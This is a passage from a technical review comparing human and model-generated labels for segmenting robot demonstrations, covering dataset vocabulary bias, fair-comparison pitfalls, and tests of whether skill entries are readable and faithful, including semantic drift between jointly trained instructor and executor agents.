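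ALFRED's agents can handle objects in seven ways: pick up, put, open, close, switch on, switch off and slice. They cannot pour, wipe or fold. Inferences about what ALFRED lacks are safer than the ones about MiniRTS, because the planner could not have produced the missing behaviour.

### How a cutting rule favours some skills

Suppose a robot spends a minute putting away four mugs, then picks up a cloth and spends a minute wiping the counter in 20 strokes. The table compares three ways of cutting this recording, ignoring the short time it takes to fetch the cloth.

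| Where the cuts fall | Segments | Segments with wiping | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the gripper closes or opens | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Every five seconds | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| At gripper changes and where the cloth changes direction | 29 | 20 | 69% |

With the first rule, each mug produces one segment for reaching and one for carrying, while all the wiping goes into a single segment. A designer who keeps only the most frequent skills could easily drop wiping, although it takes up half the recording. Pouring has the same problem, because the gripper stays closed around the cup. The third rule has the opposite bias unless a later step joins the wiping strokes.

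Zhu and colleagues, whose AtomSkill splits demonstrations wherever the gripper changes state, say this rule is less reliable for continuous behaviour such as spreading sauce. It caused no obvious trouble in one of their tests, where the robot picked up an eraser and wiped a whiteboard successfully in every trial. Wiping always followed picking up the eraser, so the robot didn't need a separate instruction for it. It would need one if it sometimes had to put the eraser away instead.

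In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026) split 91 simulated kitchen tasks into eight kinds of short movement, cutting where the gripper or the arm's movement changed. The resulting vocabulary is very detailed for moving objects. Moving an apple into a bowl takes seven steps, from reaching for the apple to pulling back the arm. They also kept labels for larger subtasks and whole tasks, which reduces the bias because an instructor can ask for something the short movements don't name.

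### Words and languages in robot datasets

Audits of robot datasets have found few verbs and little variety in how people combine them with objects. According to *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, the 577 distinct instructions in RT-1, a large set of kitchen-robot recordings, use only 49 different words. Five of these are brand names, such as "coke" and "redbull", and six are verbs. The words "not", "if" and "two" never appear. Bananas are often "picked" but never "moved". These limits partly reflect what the robot could do, and probably also what was in the laboratory's kitchen.

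The same audit found that fewer than 1% of commands contained a negation, and only four verbs appeared in every robot dataset it covered: move, close, open and pick. People may use a narrow range of verbs even when they choose their own words. In BridgeData V2, the people operating the robot wrote the instructions, yet *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) found only 17 kinds of verb with at least 30 recordings each.

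A robot trained on narrow wording can fail when people use other words. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) found that a simulated robot controlled by π0.5 always succeeded when told to "switch on the stove", but succeeded only 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". They also showed videos of 12 tasks to 37 acquaintances, aged 11 to 85, and asked how they would request each one. An earlier policy, π0, succeeded 23.0% of the time with these requests and 36.1% with the original instructions, though the second figure is less certain because it comes from only 12 instructions. π0 had already trained on reworded instructions, which is the usual remedy, but this had not solved the problem.

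Most robot datasets also use English. In *Beyond English*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) machine-translated the instructions for LIBERO's simulated tasks and tested several policies that had trained mainly on English instructions. The table shows the change in success rate from English, in percentage points, on ten tasks. These tasks share one scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know which task to do. The second policy builds on Qwen, a vision-language model whose training included a lot of Chinese.

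| Instruction | π0.5 | Qwen-based policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −78.0 | −3.0 |
| French | −84.5 | −78.0 |
| Russian | −88.5 | −91.5 |
| Arabic | −85.5 | −79.0 |
| None | −85.0 | −90.5 |

A translated instruction was usually about as useful as none. The Qwen-based policy succeeded in Chinese, which suggests that the text a model learned from before its robot training can make a large difference.

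Tests that don't require the instruction can hide this bias. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) reports that on LIBERO tasks that involve putting groceries in a basket, one policy succeeded 98.4% of the time in English and 97.8% in Spanish. On the ten tasks that share a scene, its success rate fell from 97.9% in English to 11.2% in Spanish.

### Biases in labels written by models

A vision-language model may describe something that isn't in the recording. *Critic in the Loop* (2026) warns of severe hallucinations in automatic annotation and attributes them to a lack of physical constraints. *PrimitiveVLA* (2026) reports labelling noise in under 5% of cases on LIBERO and under 10% on RLBench, another set of simulated tasks. The noise includes neighbouring movements merged into one, and outlines that drift off an object or mark the wrong part. Errors could be more common in real homes, which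 contain more clutter.

Models can also add steps that a task usually needs but that the robot skipped. *ProcVLM* (2026) first gives a model the task and the video and asks for subtasks that "should lead to the completion of the overall task". If the robot left a drawer open, this wording could encourage the model to list closing it anyway. A second prompt asks the model to find each planned subtask in the video or mark it "not present". This can remove an invented step, but it can't add a real one that the plan left out.

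The risk is more than theoretical, since the models that Wu and colleagues tested without images could still often name the current action.

The first prompt in *ProcVLM* also limits the model to nine patterns, including "Grasp", "Place", "Push" and "Rotate". Pouring fits under tilting the gripper, but wiping with a cloth fits none of them. "Push" comes closest, but the prompt allows it only for moving an object without grasping it. The model will probably mislabel wiping or leave it unlabeled.

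Other rules affect how mistakes and pauses appear in the labels. If the robot tries something several times, the second *ProcVLM* prompt calls for the final success, which leaves earlier failures unlabeled. *CycleVLA* (2026) has the opposite problem because, like the LeRobot tool, it assigns every moment to a subtask, even a fumble.

Some evidence suggests that corrections should have their own labels. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra short demonstrations of how to correct errors, it closed a lid in five of ten attempts, up from two.

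### Do automatic labels remove human bias?

Automatic labelling removes some human faults, such as typing errors and tiredness. But the labelling model learned its vocabulary from human text, and researchers choose its prompt and list of verbs. The prompt may affect the model much as guidelines affect crowdworkers. *ProcVLM* includes examples such as "Grasp the red block" in its prompt, and running the prompt with and without them would show whether they influence the labels.

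Model-written text can also be more repetitive than human text, even when almost every sentence is different. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* compares Alpaca, a set of instructions written by a language model, with OASST2, a set written by people. In Alpaca, 99.8% of the instructions are unique, compared with 93.3% in OASST2, but pairs of Alpaca instructions share more words in the same order. Their average overlap score is 0.10, compared with 0.05 for OASST2. These are instructions for chatbots, and the two sets cover different requests, so this is only indirect evidence about robot labels.

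When one model labels many datasets, its biases can spread further than any single crowdworker's. *PDRVLA* (2026) used Qwen3.8-27B to label subtasks in at least 16 collections, with about 805,000 examples. By comparison, the most productive OpenBookQA writer wrote 24% of one dataset. If the model regularly calls wiping "moving the cloth", all of these collections could lack the same wiping labels, and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

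Automatic labeling replaces the varied tendencies of many annotators with the more uniform tendencies of one model, which may be better or worse for a particular inventory. It therefore cannot be assumed to remove human bias.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

More annotators can reduce the influence of any one person, but they can't describe behaviour that the recordings lack. Geva and colleagues recommend testing on examples from people who wrote none of the training data, which reveals the bias but doesn't remove it. Longer guidelines may not help. In five of the 14 datasets that Parmar and colleagues studied, workers used the main pattern even more often than the guidelines did, and most of those guidelines had ten or more examples. They suggest showing each worker a different random selection from a growing pool of examples. They did not test this remedy, though their experiment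 supports the idea that examples matter.

Collecting commands through conversation may make them more varied. In SCOUT, a dataset of people talking freely to a robot, 39% of the sentences are unique, compared with less than 2% in the robot-training datasets in the same audit. Most SCOUT commands concern navigation, though, so the difference may not come from conversation alone.

The evidence for varying the wording is stronger. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) describes a small robot model trained with 20 paraphrases of each of 40 instructions. Without the paraphrases, its score on reworded instructions fell from 86.9% to 74.6%, while its other scores hardly changed. Paraphrases must keep the meaning, so the prompt in *CoBoVLA* (2026) forbids adding, dropping or changing any object, location, count or step. This rule keeps the paraphrases accurate, but it also means they can't add a missing skill.

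Translation can add languages to an instruction set. *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026) states that no Greek robot data exists, so the researchers machine-translated English instructions. These translations can teach a robot Greek words for its existing tasks, but they won't include requests that only a Greek speaker would have thought of.

Another option is to reword the user's request before the robot receives it. Watts and Cui used a language model to analyze which wordings worked and write 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" instead of changing it to "dish". Rewriting requests under these rules raised π0's success rate from 23.0% to about 28%. The gain is useful, but the language in the training data remains narrow.

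Checking against the recorded state can catch some invented steps. If the gripper never closed, the robot can't have grasped anything with it. In a simulator, a program can also check whether the named object moved. Such records are less useful for distinguishing wiping from polishing, because the movements may be the same.

Verification is weaker when the model that wrote the labels also checks them. *MachEmbodied-U0* uses GPT-5.5 to propose, refine and verify its labels, so the model may accept a step it invented earlier. People would then never see the mistake, because they review only labels that keep failing verification.

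Human review of a random sample measures common errors well. Liu and colleagues checked 500 labels, which gives their accuracy figure a margin of error of about two points. But a sample of this size can easily miss a rare skill. If a skill makes up 0.2% of the segments, the chance that it doesn't appear in the sample is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reviewing 20 examples of every label would show much more reliably which rare labels are wrong. Reviewers would also need to check some segments chosen without regard to their labels, to find skills that the model never labels.

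## Which origin produces the better agent?

Nobody has yet shown that either human or automatic annotation generally produces the better agent. Most published comparisons that seem to favour one also change the network, the amount of data or the length of the segments. The better-controlled comparisons suggest that where segments begin and end matters more than whether a person or a program labelled them.

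### What a fair test keeps the same

Suppose we train one agent on the job list from the kitchen example and another on the grip list, and the first does better. We can attribute the difference to the job list only if both agents had the same recordings, networks and amount of training. Even then, the lists differ both in where they divide the recordings and in what they call the segments. To separate these two effects, we would need a third agent trained on the person's cuts with the program's names, and a fourth trained on the program's cuts with the person's names. We would also have to account for the number of segments, since the program made ten and the person made three.

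A fair test also needs enough attempts. If two equally good agents each succeed half the time and we give each one 30 attempts, their scores will differ by 10 percentage points or more in about half of such tests.

### Better cuts or more labels?

Sharma and colleagues came close to a fair test with (SL)³, which learns from a few human annotations and labels the other demonstrations itself. They trained several versions with the same networks on ALFRED:

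| What the agent learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| 2,000 demonstrations with human step labels | 52% |
| The same 2,000, plus 19,000 that (SL)³ labelled itself | 56% |
| All 21,000 with human step labels | 58% |
| True segment boundaries | 65% |

The second and third rows are the fair comparison, because they differ only in the source of the labels for 19,000 demonstrations. The automatic labels raised the score by four points, and human labels would have added two more. At ALFRED's rate of $0.70 per directive, the human labels would cost $13,300.

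In the last row, the agent received the boundaries from ALFRED's planner instead of inferring them. Sharma and colleagues don't state whether this version had all the human labels or a tenth of them, so the baseline could be 58% or 56%. True boundaries therefore added seven or nine points, more than the two points from extra human labels. Hoepner and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since bad cuts did far more harm in their tests than bad names.

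This is good evidence that it matters where the cuts fall, but not that people place them better. The boundaries came from the planner's record, which doesn't exist when a person steers the robot.

The scores also come from a strict offline test. A subtask counts only if the predicted actions match the recorded ones exactly, so an agent that takes a different route to the same table fails. When the agents acted in the simulator, (SL)³ with all the human labels completed 53% of subtasks. A two-level agent that learned from undivided lists of instructions completed 39%, and an agent with no instructions completed 25%.

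Whole tasks were much harder. With a tenth of the labels, (SL)³ completed none of them by itself. It completed 16.1% when a separate program handled navigation, and 40.4% when that program had full information about the house.

Cuts seem to have helped mainly by separating long walks from the short actions between them. Sharma and colleagues made a version of the dataset in which the robot jumps straight to each place, which shortened the average demonstration from 50 actions to 9. On this version, (SL)³ scored 55.6%, the two-level agent without cuts 56.7%, and the agent without instructions 53.6%.

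### Why LAST's lead is hard to interpret

Fu and colleagues report that LAST, which merges short segments produced by GPT-4 into numbered skills, completed 52% of ALFRED subtasks, compared with 34% for (SL)³ and 45% for plain imitation, where an agent copies the recorded actions without using skills. These results seem to clearly favor GPT-4's segmentation over human annotation.

However, the same (SL)³ figures for the eight kinds of subtask also appear in Sharma and colleagues' paper, where they average 53% and belong to the version with all the human labels. The two papers must have averaged them differently. The table compares the published averages with plain means, which count each kind of subtask equally.

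| Agent | Published by Fu and colleagues | Plain mean | Plain mean without walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAST | 52 | 59.3 | 61.4 |
| LOVE | 47 | 55.1 | 57.6 |
| (SL)³ | 34 | 52.8 | 58.1 |
| LISA | 46 | 48.9 | 50.4 |
| Plain imitation, LAST's network | 45 | 43.5 | 43.9 |
| Plain imitation, older network | 17 | 25.0 | 26.6 |

Fu and colleagues' averages seem to give common subtasks more weight. If walking counts for half, picking up and putting down for a fifth each, and the other five kinds of subtask together for a tenth, the results come within 1.5 points of every average they published.

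Both ways of averaging are reasonable, but they rank the agents differently. (SL)³ is 11 points behind plain imitation with LAST's network in the published averages and 9 points ahead in the simple means. The order changes because (SL)³ completed only 15% of walking subtasks, while LAST completed 44%. Sharma and colleagues had expected trouble with walking, because a robot given only a goal has to explore and ALFRED's demonstrations never show exploring, so they tried separate walking programs. Excluding walking subtasks, LAST's lead over (SL)³ shrinks from 18 points to about 3.

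The networks differ too. The last two rows of the table are both plain imitation, with no skills or cuts, yet their published averages differ by 28 points. Differences in how the agents process images and choose objects can therefore change the average by more than the gap between LAST and (SL)³.

LOVE and LISA are better comparisons because Fu and colleagues rebuilt them with LAST's network. LOVE finds skills by compression, without language, and LAST beats it by about five points. LISA did worse than LAST even when given the same GPT-4 segmentation, so the segmentation alone does not account for LAST's performance.

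Even a five-point lead may be partly luck. Fu and colleagues report six results for LAST with different numbers of skills, with averages from 47.0% to 52.1%, and use the best one in their main comparison. Two of the six used the same weight for the compression penalty, but one found 9 skills and completed 40.4% of heating subtasks, while the other found 11 skills and completed 82.0%.

### Replacing GPT-4's segments with ALFRED's

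Fu and colleagues describe the closest thing to a direct test in an appendix. They replaced GPT-4's segments and descriptions with ALFRED's own segments and the crowdworkers' instructions for them, and kept the recordings and the rest of LAST the same. Three other versions each lacked one part of the method.

Fu and colleagues tested every version on six whole household tasks, one from each of six categories. They kept the executor fixed and trained the instructor in the simulator with reinforcement learning. An agent that started without any skills never succeeded at any of the tasks. They report the results as learning curves and a written description, without a table of final success rates.

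| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full LAST | Best overall |
| ALFRED's segments and instructions | Worse overall, with segments that were hard to merge into reusable skills |
| No GPT-4 cuts | 100% success at examining a keychain under a lamp, complete failure at the other five tasks |
| No GPT-4 descriptions | Best at the cleaning task, complete failure at the keychain task, generally worse |
| Permission to split GPT-4's pieces | Struggled to find reusable skills |

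Fu and colleagues attribute the second result to segment length. They say that ALFRED usually divides a recording into four or five segments, whereas GPT-4 divided the 44 actions of their printed example into 13. Since LAST can only merge segments, it can't recover a short skill from a long one. The test therefore shows that LAST works better with short segments, but not that GPT-4 divides recordings better than a person would if asked for segments of the same length.

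The comparison also doesn't really test human-chosen boundaries. Fu and colleagues describe ALFRED's segments as human-labelled, but the planner set the boundaries. Shridhar and colleagues report 7.5 segments per task rather than four or five, so the two papers may count segments differently.

A fairer comparison would ask GPT-4 for as many segments as ALFRED has. It would then test each segmentation with each source's wording, because the existing test changes segmentation and wording together.

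### Cuts that suit the executor

LAST's preference for short pieces suggests that no set of cuts is best for every agent. *RDD* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for robots whose executor has already been trained. It keeps the executor fixed and changes only the cuts in the demonstrations used to train the instructor. If those cuts produce subtasks the executor wasn't trained on, the instructor learns to give instructions the executor can't carry out well.

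Their method compares each possible segment with the most similar one in the executor's training data, and chooses the cuts with the highest total score:

score = −n · ( d + α · |1 − n/n′| ), added up over all segments

Here n is the number of frames in the proposed segment, n′ is the number in its nearest match, d measures how much their first and last images differ, and α sets the importance of length.

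Suppose a robot picks up a knife in 20 frames and slices a tomato in 40, and let α be 1. If the executor practised these as two skills, each piece might match its counterpart with d = 0.1, and the two segments would score −20 × 0.1 − 40 × 0.1 = −6. A single 60-frame segment might have the slicing skill as its nearest match, with d = 0.5 because it starts from a different image. It would score −60 × (0.5 + 0.5) = −60, so the method would cut after the robot picks up the knife. But if the executor had practised the whole job in 60 frames, the single segment could score −6, and cutting it would probably lower the score.

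Yan and colleagues report better results in simulation and on real-world tasks than with UVD, a method that cuts where the images change sharply. Both methods are automatic, so the experiment doesn't compare machines with people, but it suggests that household steps that seem sensible to a person could be wrong for a particular executor.

### Human and machine labels for the same recordings

*Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models* (Blank et al., 2024) provides the closest comparison between crowdworkers' labels and machine-generated ones. Its method, NILS, detects objects in a video, tracks how they move and change, and uses a language model to turn each change into an instruction. Blank and colleagues trained the same robot policy, Octo, on the same recordings from BridgeData V2, once with the original human labels and once with labels from NILS.

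On a real robot, the two versions each made 15 attempts at putting a spoon on a towel and 15 at putting toy sushi in a bowl. The published success rates of 60% with human labels and 63% with NILS correspond to 18 and 19 successes out of 30, a difference too small to show which labels are better.

In simulation, human labels did slightly better than NILS labels, with 4.2% success against 2.8%, but both rates are too low to be very informative. The rate of grasping the right object is more useful, and Blank and colleagues report that it averaged 41.7% with human labels and 29.6% with NILS. However, their figures for the three separate tasks average 35.3% for human labels, so the real gap may be about six points instead of twelve.

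In another test, on the recordings made for RT-1, NILS led the original labels by 3.1% to 1.9%. Those labels were fixed commands, so the test did not compare NILS with crowdworkers. Poor machine labels clearly did harm, since the policy trained on BridgeData V2 recordings labelled by Gemini alone never succeeded in simulation.

NILS works without a human instruction, but many newer methods need one. *InstructVLA* (2025) reports that GPT-4o annotated successfully 95.4% of the time when given three images and the original human instruction. It did much worse in a test on 100 examples without the instruction. These methods compare a human label with a machine's expansion of that label, so they can show whether adding detail helps but not whether the human annotator was unnecessary.

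*How to Instruct Your Robot* tests a captioning method, DeMiAn, by changing only the language and keeping the recordings, network and actions the same. On 17 simulated kitchen tasks from RoboCasa, the policy succeeded 44% of the time with the dataset's short labels. Adding one kind of machine-written caption gave average success rates between 38% and 46%, depending on the kind. When a small model wrote a caption suited to each task from the first camera images, success rose to 49%.

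Each of these figures rests on 1,700 attempts, so luck in the attempts alone is unlikely to explain the five-point gain. But the researchers trained the small model on measurements of which captions helped with each of the 17 tasks, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks. The short labels also contain less information than the captions, and nobody tested equally detailed captions written by people.

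A second test is closer to how an agent uses an instruction inventory. The researchers combined familiar skills into 18 longer tasks and gave the robot the next short instruction as it finished each stage. The policy trained on short labels succeeded in 19% of attempts. The policy trained with captions succeeded in 22% with the same short instructions, and in 18% when the small model wrote the instructions. With 360 attempts per condition, differences this small may be due to chance.

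TREAD, which adds shorter segments and new wordings to the original data, has similarly modest overall results. Kuramshin and colleagues relabelled 570 recordings and gave each policy 30 attempts at every test task:

| Training data | π0-FAST, average | Octo, average | π0-FAST, both goals of familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 49% | 41% | 57% |
| Plus new segments | 50% | 45% | 43% |
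| Plus new segments and wordings | 53% | 47% | 57% |

The averages have standard errors of 10 to 12 points, larger than any of the gains. The comparison also slightly favours TREAD, because Kuramshin and colleagues tried several proportions of old and new data and reported the best, whereas training on the original data alone left no proportion to tune. For Octo on reworded single-goal tasks, success with the full method ranged from 69% to 89% depending on the proportion.

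More detailed machine labels may also make an agent worse. In *RoboInF* (2026), a test of how faithfully robots follow instructions, two policies were trained on relabelled demonstrations and received detailed commands from a vision-language model as they worked. Their average joint success, a stricter measure than task completion, was lower than that of policies given ordinary task instructions. The comparison changed both the training labels and the live commands, so either could be responsible.

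CAST's larger gains don't isolate the effect of labels either, because Glossop and colleagues added new robot movements as well as new words.

### What the money buys

Machine labels can be worth using even if they don't produce a better agent, because they cost much less. Blank and colleagues estimate that NILS labelled 31,000 recordings for about $200, compared with about $5,000 for crowdworkers. Results on the real robot were similar, though that comparison rests on only 30 attempts.

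Captions also cost little compared with the gains they might bring. At the price given in *How to Instruct Your Robot*, writing all four kinds for its 11,000 RoboCasa clips would cost about $50, not counting the cost of training the small model. On two other simulated tests, the policy trained with captions matched the one trained without them while using about 62% less computing, counting the computing needed to write the captions.

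The $4,800 that NILS saves could pay for people to correct about 48 hours of video at Wei and colleagues' rate of $100 per hour. It would make sense to start with the segment boundaries. In a test on 14 long recordings, Blank and colleagues found that NILS named 66% of segments correctly when it set the boundaries itself and 84% when it was given the true boundaries.

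## Can a person predict what the agent will do from an entry?

An agent can succeed at its tasks even if the entries in its inventory mislead the people who read them. An entry is readable if a person understands its words, and faithful if the executor does what those words describe. The grip list's "put the knife on the counter" is readable but not faithful, because it leaves out the slicing of a tomato. Faithfulness doesn't apply to a skill code such as 14 until somebody names it, because the code has no words.

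People who have to approve a plan before a robot carries it out may approve something they didn't want if an entry is readable but unfaithful. When they can't read an entry, they at least know that they need to find out more.

### Three tests

An association test checks whether particular words tend to occur with particular entries. In a fixed-entry test, the researchers give the executor one entry for a whole episode and watch what it does. In a prediction test, people who did not build the agent read an entry and predict what the agent will do, and the researchers compare the predictions with what happens.

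The knife entry would pass an association test because it appears whenever a request involves a knife. A fixed-entry test with a tomato on the board would show that the robot slices it. In a prediction test, most people would wrongly expect the robot just to put the knife down.

A prediction test needs a comparison group that sees only the scene, because people can guess a lot without the entry. If a robot is holding a wet mug next to a drying rack, almost anyone can guess what comes next. If the comparison group is right 70% of the time, and people who also read the entry are right 80% of the time, the entry has added only ten percentage points.

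### The words that go with LISA's codes

Garg and colleagues present word clouds as evidence that people can interpret the numbered codes that LISA learns from whole-task instructions. To make the clouds, they ran the agent on test instructions, recorded which codes the instructor chose, and counted every word of an instruction toward each code chosen for it. If the instructor chose codes 14 and 2 for "close the drawer and turn the faucet right", both "drawer" and "faucet" would count toward both codes.

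Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the clouds noisy and explain that the data doesn't record which words led to which code. The clouds are clearest for the simulated robot arm, where each task has almost its own vocabulary. In BabyAI, most instructions use the same few words, so several codes have similar clouds. A reader also needs to know the dataset. The cloud for closing the drawer includes "container", which the dataset uses as a synonym for "drawer" but an outsider might take to mean a jar.

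Mutual information measures an association of this kind with a single number. It is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

MI(z; l) = H(z) − H(z | l)

Here z is the code and l is the instruction. H(z) is the uncertainty about the code before we know the instruction, and H(z | l) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. Suppose an instructor has only two codes, and we count its choices in 100 runs:

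| Instruction | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| "Close the drawer" | 40 | 10 |
| "Turn the faucet" | 10 | 40 |

Each code occurs in half the runs, so H(z) is 1 bit. Once we know the instruction, one code has probability 0.8 and the other 0.2, so the remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.28 bits. It would be 1 bit if each instruction always led to its own code, and zero if all four counts were 25.

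This calculation does not depend on what the robot does. If code A made the robot open the drawer instead of closing it, the mutual information would still be 0.28 bits.

Garg and colleagues' estimate of mutual information for LISA has a further weakness. They calculated it from probabilities rather than from counts of words or choices, giving each code a probability that falls with its distance from the vector the instructor produces. That vector depends on what the robot sees as well as on the instruction, so the estimate could rise because the instructor had learned to distinguish situations more sharply. Its rise during training is therefore weak evidence that the codes have meanings people could read.

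### What happens when code 14 stays on

The fixed-entry test gives better evidence. Garg and colleagues switched off LISA's instructor and fed code 14 to the executor for an entire episode. The robot closed the drawer "with a high degree of success" from a range of starting positions, though they do not give a percentage. LISA suits this test well because its executor never receives the instruction, so the instruction could not have prompted the robot to close the drawer.

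They also checked whether the instructor chose code 14 because of the command or only because an open drawer was in view. They started with the drawer wide open and varied the command. "Close drawer", "close container" and "push drawer" each produced code 14 in all 20 runs. Eight commands for other actions on the drawer, such as "open drawer" and "rotate container", never produced it in 20 runs each. Neither did commands such as "close mug" and "push faucet". LISA could not carry out "push container", which should also mean closing the drawer.

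Together, these checks are good evidence that "close the drawer" is an accurate name for code 14. But it is the only one of the 20 codes that Garg and colleagues examined so thoroughly. They also print a sequence of images for code 4, captioned "turn faucet left". In their results for individual tasks, LISA closed the drawer 100% of the time and turned the faucet left 0% of the time. The images and the results may come from different training runs, but a person who relied on the caption when planning with code 4 could find that the agent fails to turn the faucet left.

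Garg and colleagues tried planning by hand. For "close the drawer and turn the faucet right", they read the word clouds and chose code 14 for 20 steps, then code 2 for another 20. They show one attempt that worked and one in which the robot closed the drawer but pulled it open again while trying to turn the faucet. They found that planning by hand worked less well than using the trained instructor, because a code's effect depends on the situation as well as the language, and people can interpret only the language. This comes close to a prediction test, but the people choosing the codes had built the agent and knew its data.

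### Names that researchers chose themselves

Fu and colleagues looked at the segments belonging to each of the five LAST skills that recurred in every training run, then named the skills by hand. They support the names with charts of the actions in each skill. For example, more than 70% of the actions in "navigate in kitchen / bedroom" are steps forward.

These names describe segments that the researchers had already seen. To test whether the names help predict what the agent will do, one person could name the skills from half of the segments, and someone else could try to match the names to the other half. The five names also don't cover the whole inventory, since one set of learned skills had six others, although the agent switched to them much less often.

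A fixed-entry test of LAST would need to be more elaborate than LISA's because LAST's executor receives the goal along with the code. Someone could keep the code for "take from open receptacle" fixed and change the goal from heating a potato to washing a cup. If the robot took the potato in the first case and the cup in the second, the name would be accurate but incomplete. If it walked away in the second case, the name would be wrong. Fu and colleagues did not run such a test, and they conclude only that people can interpret the skills "to some extent".

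Zhu and colleagues make a stronger claim for LOKI, that its skills align with human intuition. They support this with a plot in which segments of the same known subtask cluster around a common centre. The centres for opening the microwave and opening a hinged cabinet are close together, which makes sense because both tasks involve swinging a door. The plot is reasonable evidence that LOKI groups similar movements, but the only human intuition involved is the researchers' own. None of the papers on LISA, LAST and LOKI includes a study with outside participants.

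*Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* tested prediction with a language model instead of people. The model received the readable labels of skills mined from computer sessions and had to predict the next skill in a session. After training, it was right 20.5% of the time, while a simple baseline based on how often each skill occurs was right 34.9% of the time. Readable labels were not enough to make the next skill predictable in this test, but the fault may lie in the model's training rather than the labels, and people might do better.

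### Orders that MiniRTS players wrote

The entries in the MiniRTS list were readable from the start because players had typed them for other people to follow. Hu and colleagues watched their agent play and found that it carried out most orders much as a person would. For example, it often built exactly three dragons when told to build three.

The executor sometimes acted when no order called for it. Hu and colleagues say this happened because it copied human players who had done the same, and because it had partly failed to learn how actions depend on orders. The instructor also gave orders to attack with units it did not have. A person can't predict what the executor will do from such an order, because the executor can't carry it out.

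Their results also give a rough idea of how much an order helps predict the actions that follow. They trained one executor without orders and others with them, and measured how well each predicted what human players did. The average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the players' actions, was 3.15 without orders and 2.88 with the recurrent encoder. The difference of 0.27 means that knowing the orders raised this probability by about 31% at a typical moment. The association is real but modest, probably because much of what an army does next, such as continuing to mine, is already clear from the state of the game.

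The executor's actions also depend on earlier orders, so a person who reads only "Attack" lacks some of the information that determines the army's behaviour. Any prediction test on MiniRTS should show participants those orders too.

### How training can reverse a word

The MiniRTS executor learned from people, so its behaviour at first matched the words of its instructions at least roughly. Semantic drift can destroy that match if the instructor and executor then train together only to succeed. Jacob and colleagues use a game with only two messages to explain how this happens.

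The instructor sees a triangle or a square, equally often, and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees the message but not the shape, and pushes one of two buttons. The pair earns a point for red after a triangle and for blue after a square, whatever the message was. Let x be the probability that the instructor names the correct button, and y the probability that the executor pushes the button named. Then:

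chance of a point = x · y + (1 − x) · (1 − y)

The pair can score every time with either x = y = 1, where the words keep their ordinary meanings, or x = y = 0, where the instructor always names the wrong button and the executor always does the opposite of what it is told. Both earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the ordinary meaning of "push red".

Training moves each probability in the direction that raises the score. In suitable units of time, the speeds are:

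- speed of x = y − ½
- speed of y = x − ½

If the instructor is wrong more often than right, x − ½ is negative, and training makes the executor less obedient. Adding the two speeds gives x + y − 1, so x + y moves away from 1 ever faster, rising if it starts above 1 and falling if it starts below. Subtracting them shows that the gap between x and y shrinks. Jacob and colleagues prove that the words' meanings reverse whenever x + y starts below 1.

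Suppose the executor starts with y = 0.7, so it usually obeys, but the instructor starts with x = 0.2. The sum is 0.9, and we can calculate what follows:

| Time | Instructor names the correct button (x) | Executor obeys (y) | Chance of a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 2.25 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| End | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

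The instructor improves a little at first, because the executor is still obedient enough that correct messages raise the score. But the executor's obedience, y, falls faster, and once it drops below 0.5, correct messages lower the score. A researcher who followed only the score would see it rise steadily from 38% to 100%. If the instructor had started at 0.4, the sum would have been 1.1 and both words would have kept their meanings.

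Mutual information between the message and the button would not reveal the reversal either. It starts at 0.12 bits, falls to zero when y reaches 0.5, and then rises to one bit. By the end, the message completely determines the button, but a person who took the words literally would predict the wrong button every time.

### Why a second task helps

Jacob and colleagues propose training one executor on several tasks at once, with a separate instructor for each. In the two-message game, they add a second task with the opposite rule, blue for a triangle and red for a square. Both instructors start out the same, sending "push red" for a triangle with probability 0.2. That message is correct under the original rule and wrong under the opposite one, so the first instructor is right 20% of the time and the second is right 80% of the time.

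The original task now pushes the executor towards disobedience as strongly as the new task pushes it towards obedience, so y stays at 0.7 at first. Since the executor obeys more often than not, both instructors do better by naming the correct button, and they begin to do so more often. The net push is then towards obedience, and y rises to 1.

Jacob and colleagues prove that this always happens if the executor starts above 0.5 and the instructors start out identical, however poor their first messages are. The proof covers only agents that each have one adjustable number, which could not, for instance, learn to push red for both messages. It also assumes that the two tasks are exact opposites, which real tasks rarely are.

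### Drift in MiniRTS

Jacob and colleagues therefore also tried the idea in MiniRTS. They started with an instructor and an executor that had learned by imitating people and together won 30.3% of their games against scripted opponents. They then trained one pair jointly on wins and losses in the ordinary game. For the multitask version, they trained a single executor on the ordinary game and two variants with different unit strengths, where, for example, archers are no longer the best defence against dragons. Each variant had its own instructor.

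To look for drift, they paired each executor with the instructor that had only imitated people, and so still used words as people do, instead of the one it had trained with. The table gives the percentage of ordinary games won.

| Executor's training | With its own instructor | With the human-meaning instructor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 65.7 | 48.4 |
| Three versions of the game | 76.5 | 60.7 |
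| Ordinary game, three times as long | 86.9 | 59.2 |
| Three versions, three times as long | 90.6 | 67.2 |

Drift cannot explain all of the fall from 65.7% to 48.4%. The human-meaning instructor had never been trained to win, so it probably gave worse orders even when the executor understood them. The multitask executor lost almost as much from the change, 15.8 points compared with 17.3, so its lead over the other executor grew only from 10.8 points to 12.3.

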